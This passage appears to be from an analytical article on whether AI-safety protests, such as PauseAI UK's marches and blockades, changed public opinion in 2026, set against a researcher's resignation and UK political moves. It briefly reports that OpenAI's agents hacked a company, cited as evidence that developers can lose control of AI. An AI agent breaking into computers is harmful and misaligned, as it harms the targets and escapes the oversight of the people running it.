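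The hack made it much easier to believe that companies can lose control of what they build, which is a disputed step in the argument that AI could kill everyone. It doesn't prove the conclusion. The agents broke into computers, and people found out and responded. An extinction would need far more capable systems that people could not stop.

In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI leaders of "gambling with our lives". Miller said that his group's first protest, in 2023, drew two people, and that growth had been fairly steady until "suddenly last week it has all completely changed". He attributed the change to Coxon telling the world that AI researchers earnestly believe AI could kill us all.

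Coxon's resignation, like Kaufmyn's jail term, was a personal sacrifice that signaled sincerity. He left two months before a stock offering that created many paper millionaires, though he may have kept some shares. Because he had worked at the company, his resignation also gave the public some evidence about what people who build AI believe.

The same events make it very difficult to credit protesters with any change in opinion. Between early July and mid-September 2026, the San Francisco march took place, OpenAI's agents hacked a company, police arrested the Washington students, Kaufmyn went to jail, and Coxon resigned. A comparison of June and October polls would measure the combined effect of all of these. The surge in sign-ups came about a month after Kaufmyn's jailing and immediately after Coxon spoke out, which suggests the hack and the insiders' warnings contributed more to it than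 the arrests did.

Politicians' statements are also hard to attribute to protest. In September, more than 70 British parliamentarians pressed the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support international safeguards on superintelligence, according to IBTimes UK's *Burnham Urged To Back Kill Switch for Superintelligent AI* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026) reported that on 1 December he urged world leaders to agree on global safeguards. Protesters had gone to Downing Street between these two events, but ControlAI, which holds no demonstrations, had already persuaded MPs and members of the House of Lords to sign a statement on extinction risk.

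Protest groups can more safely claim that they were ready. When tens of thousands of people became frightened in the same fortnight, they could join PauseAI UK, which already had a name, a website and three years of practice. This contribution did not depend on anyone being arrested.

Researchers would need to separate the effect of protest on opinion from the effect of the news. They could randomly assign people to read about a blockade, a lawful march or the July hack, then ask them how likely they think extinction is and how much AI matters to them compared with other issues. They could also survey the same people before and after a protest, as Kenward and Brick did in 2019. But that only works if a good share of the public hears about the protest, and a march of 300 people in a city of nine million is probably too small.
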